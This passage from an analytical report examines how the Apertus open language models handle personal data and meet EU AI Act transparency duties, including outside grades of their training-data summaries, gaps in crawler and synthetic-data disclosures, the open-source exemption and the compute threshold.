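The makers also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Hugging Face counted 528 downloads in one month for just one version, the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training. A downloaded copy works without a connection to the makers. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable and allows people to pass the model on. If the makers published a corrected model, the old one would keep running wherever its users didn't replace it.

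For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative collects email addresses on the official download page, so it could now tell those users when a filter is available, if its privacy policy allows this. It still couldn't reach people who got their copy from someone else, or make anyone install the filter.

### Data from conversations

People often tell chatbots things they would never put on a website. The post-training data for Apertus 1 includes 298,556 examples from WildChat, about 7% of the examples in the main instruction-training stage. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, which the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. Apertus's makers also added WildChat prompts to the later stage that adjusts the model's behaviour on controversial topics.

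Consent gives these conversations a better legal footing than web pages, but it covers only the person who was typing. A user who pastes in a colleague's email for translation can't consent for the colleague. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the personal data filter as a step for pretraining data. For the post-training data, they describe checks on licences, quality and overlap with test questions, but none for personal data. Post-training examples should be handled at least as carefully as web pages, because they teach a model directly how to answer.

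A newer arrangement lets users of Apertus itself contribute. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the Swiss privacy company Proton made Apertus 1.5 available in its chatbot, Lumo, in September 2026. Conversations stay encrypted and private by default, but users can choose to give feedback on the model's answers, and Proton can pass that feedback to the researchers in anonymised form. The Apertus team has not had access to feedback from everyday use before.

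User feedback has the clearest legal basis of any personal data in the project, because the team can ask each person before using it. How well that consent protects people will depend on what counts as feedback. A thumbs-down reveals almost nothing, but a comment that quotes the conversation could contain anything the user typed. Removing email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs would not make such a comment anonymous.

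## The EU transparency documents and their grades

The AI Act's transparency duties govern what the makers of Apertus must disclose about their use of other people's data, while copyright and data protection law govern the use itself. The claim to meet the transparency duties is easier to check, because the evidence is a set of published documents, and outside researchers have already graded the main one.

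### The published documents

| Document | Apertus 1 | Apertus 1.5 | Duty under Article 53(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | 1 September 2025 | 17 July 2026 | (d) public summary |
| Code of Practice document | Yes | EU form links to the Apertus 1 version | (c) copyright policy |
| Model card and use policy | Yes | Yes | (b) information for downstream developers |
| Technical report | 2025 | October 2026 | (a) technical documentation |
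| Data scripts, training code, checkpoints (saved copies of the model from during training) | Yes | Yes | None |

If the open-source exemption applies, the makers had to provide only the public summary and the copyright policy, so they published much more than required. For Apertus 1.5, they also keep a public list of the training datasets with their versions and licences. Xu and colleagues call this list the authoritative record.

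Some of the documentation came late. On the July model card, the Swiss AI Initiative promised the technical report "in the coming weeks", and it followed in October. Under the template's instructions, providers are to complete the form before they place the model on the market. In the form for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute gives 14 July as the date of placement and 17 July as the form's last update, though an earlier version may have been ready in time.

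### How the grading works

The Commission provides a template for the public summary but no test of whether a completed summary is good enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed one in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and at the Mozilla Foundation.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* lists 242 questions for scoring a form on transparency and usefulness. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find, understand and act on it. An evaluator answers each question with 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the answer by a weight from 1 to 25. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement of each question's importance. For example, the format of a date has a weight of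 1, and the presence of a list of the main websites crawled has a weight of 25. Each score is the percentage of available points that the form earned. A+ starts at 95%, A at 90%, B+ at 80%, C+ at 60% and C at 50%.

Questions that don't apply drop out of the calculation. A provider that used no crawlers therefore loses nothing by leaving the crawler section empty.

The evaluators assume that an answer is correct unless something in the form contradicts it, and they change the score if someone later shows that it was false. They don't inspect the training data. The researchers regard a low-quality summary as potentially in breach of Article 53(1)(d), but a high score doesn't show that the training was lawful, because a provider could earn full marks for accurately describing data it had no right to use.

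### Why the grade for Apertus 1.5 fell

| Score | Apertus 1, March 2026 | Apertus 1, December 2026 | Apertus 1.5, August 2026 | Apertus 1.5, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 92.90% | 90% | 54.24% | 86% |
| Usefulness | 97.14% | 97% | 60.99% | 96% |
| Crawled data: transparency | 100% | 100% | 2.35% | 80% |
| Crawled data: usefulness | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0% | 100% |

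Apertus 1 received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest scores in the AI Accountability Lab's initial study. It had little competition, because no major provider had published a summary when Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) wrote their paper, more than six months after the template came out. Apertus 1 lost points mostly in the general section, where its makers described the content vaguely, didn't name the EU languages it covers, and put remarks about the data's transparency in a field meant for types of content.

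In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab gave Apertus 1.5 a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. Nearly all of the difference came from one answer, in which the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "Yes" to using crawlers but gave no details. The form should have included the crawlers' names and purposes, how they treated robots.txt and paywalls, when they ran, and which sites they mainly visited.

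Under the lab's scoring weights, the crawler section is worth up to 383 points for transparency and 83 for usefulness, excluding optional comments. Apertus 1.5 earned 9 and 0. Without that section, it would have scored about 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the same as Apertus 1.

Xu and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the tick. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, so the team had to download the pictures itself, which created "crawl-like traffic across many domains". Some of those addresses were on security blocklists, and repeated requests risked getting the supercomputer's shared internet address blocked. The makers of Apertus 1 trained it only on text, so they had no pictures to download.

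The missing details matter to image owners because a photographer who doesn't know a crawler's name can't refuse it by name in robots.txt or look for it in server logs. The form is also vague about which image collections went through opt-out filtering. Xu and colleagues are more specific in the technical report, where they recorded that filtering by domain was "not technically available" for datasets that give only the address of the image host or the name of another dataset. Under the Act, the public summary is meant for people such as this photographer, who shouldn't need to search a long technical report for the answer.

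Other providers had similar gaps. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most summaries got a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Apertus 1.5 therefore scored about average for transparency and above average for usefulness, but far below its predecessor.

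By 2 December its scores had recovered to 86% and 96%, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The July form contains almost nothing that could earn 80% for crawled data, so the makers have probably filled in the missing details since. The lab may also have changed its marking, because both releases' scores for general information fell from about 75% to 68%. The two Apertus forms now rank well above those of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has 66% for transparency and 47% for usefulness.

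By then, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but didn't. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. It mentions no proceedings against the makers of Apertus.

### Other gaps in the form

The institute also ticked "Yes" for synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model generated, but again gave no details, though the template asks what kind of data it was and which models produced it. Xu and colleagues give some of these details. They used open-weight models to rewrite uninformative image captions, and a speech generator called Qwen3-TTS to turn users' messages from about 640,000 written conversations into audio.

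The lab gave this section 100% for transparency and marked its usefulness as not applicable, although the omission resembles the one in the crawler section. The grades depend partly on how an evaluator treats unanswered questions. If the lab had counted the missing data types and model names as zeros, the August scores would have been about 51% and 58%, and the usefulness grade would have dropped from C+ to C.

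The Swiss National AI Institute wrote "N/A" under "Model dependencies", but Apertus 1.5 is Apertus 1 with further training, so the older data also shaped the new model. The form's total of 17 trillion tokens includes that data, but its list of large datasets omits FineWeb-Edu, one of the main English sources for Apertus 1. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a company to describe only the data it added if it became a model's provider by modifying someone else's model. This doesn't apply here, because the same team built both versions. A link to the first summary would have supplied most of the missing information.

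The figure of 17 trillion tokens is also right only for the larger model. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, the smaller one trained on 19 trillion. For images, the form's range of 1 million to 1 billion is consistent with Xu and colleagues' count of 821.6 million image samples for the smaller model. For audio, the form gives a range of 10,000 to 1 million hours. The first training stage alone used 110 billion audio tokens at 40 tokens a second, or about 760,000 hours. Later stages used more, so the answer is right only if the team reused many of the recordings.

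### The missing EU representative

The field for an authorised representative still contains the template's instruction that it is "Only applicable if the provider is established outside the Union". The institute is Swiss, so it can leave this field empty only under the open-source exemption. It doesn't claim the exemption in the form, and the leftover text doesn't show whether it considered the question.

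The Apache 2.0 licence supports an exemption, but the two download conditions, the use policy and the email address, put it in doubt. A use policy can add obligations that the licence doesn't contain. The Swiss National AI Institute's September 2025 policy for Apertus 1 required users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL, that is, to cover the universities' losses if someone brings a claim over how the user used the model. Apache 2.0 doesn't require this of ordinary users. If the authorities treat the policy as part of the licence, they could decide that the model no longer has a free and open-source licence as the Act understands the term.

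Collecting the email address could also disqualify Apertus from the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Under Recital 103, products that a provider monetises don't qualify, and using personal data counts as monetising unless the only purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Xu and colleagues write that the download page records users' agreement to the policy and lets the team send them updates. Sending updates comes close to the permitted purposes, but recording agreement to a policy doesn't obviously fit any of them.

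The exemption probably still applies, because the model is free, anyone can accept the conditions, and people who have downloaded it may pass it on. If it doesn't, the missing representative would be the clearest breach, because the technical report and model card already contain much of what the two documentation duties require. The makers could settle the matter by appointing a representative, or explain their position by claiming the exemption in the form.

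The omission has little effect on the grade. The lab's four questions about the representative are worth 12 points altogether, while the four about the list of crawled websites are worth 100. The weights reflect how much the information helps readers, not how serious an omission is in law.

### An unsigned code

The Swiss National AI Institute hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice. The "our Code of Practice" it refers to in the form is the project's own document, and the link leads to the version published with Apertus 1. According to the form, this document contains a summary of the project's copyright policy, so it helps to show that the makers have the policy the Act requires.

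The form also refers to the model card's "Legal aspects" section for a summary of that policy. In the Apertus 1.5 card, this section covers removal requests and the missing output filter, but not how the makers identify and honour opt-outs, which the policy must cover.

Providers can follow the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* without signing it, but according to the Code, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance by other methods. Instead of signing, the makers of Apertus could offer the AI Office their own document as evidence of compliance.

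Signing the Code would have added little on transparency. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that the transparency chapter asks providers to document details such as the model's architecture, licence and acceptable uses, which the makers of Apertus already publish. The copyright chapter's commitment to use only crawlers that obey robots.txt would have added more. The crawler section of the July form is empty, so the form does not show whether the makers' crawlers obey it.

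### The distance to the systemic-risk threshold

The open-source exemption also depends on Apertus staying out of the systemic-risk category. The larger model's training took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations over both releases, roughly three quarters of the 10^25 threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, so the makers can't treat Apertus 1.5 as a new, much smaller training run.

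Xu and colleagues also trained the model to handle longer documents, in four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. This added about 0.1 × 10^24 operations and brought the total to 7.7 × 10^24 before post-training. The team halved the number of new tokens planned for the larger model to free resources for the next Apertus pretraining project. The planned amount would have brought the total to about 8.5 × 10^24, still under the threshold.

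A later version could cross the threshold if the makers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. They would then lose the exemption and take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If they trained a new model from scratch, the count would restart from zero.

Outsiders can make this estimate because the makers publish the model's size and the amount of training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules provide no independent technical way to check the computation developers report. Readers still have to trust the published figures for Apertus, but they can at least check them against the released code and data.

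### The Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index rates how open AI models are on 14 points, including their data, weights, code, documentation and licences. Its September 2025 entry for Apertus 1 is largely favourable, describing the training data as released and documented, the weights as available in many stages and the code as well commented. The gaps it lists were mostly due to timing, as there was no preprint or peer-reviewed paper yet and no free way to use the model through an online interface. Hernández-Cano and colleagues have since published the Apertus paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

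Most of the index's questions concern whether the developers have published something and how well they have documented it. The question closest to a legal test is whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including the data sources. For this question, the Apertus entry cites the model's Apache 2.0 licence, which sets out what users may do with the weights but can't show whether the developers were entitled to train on other people's web pages, pictures and recordings.
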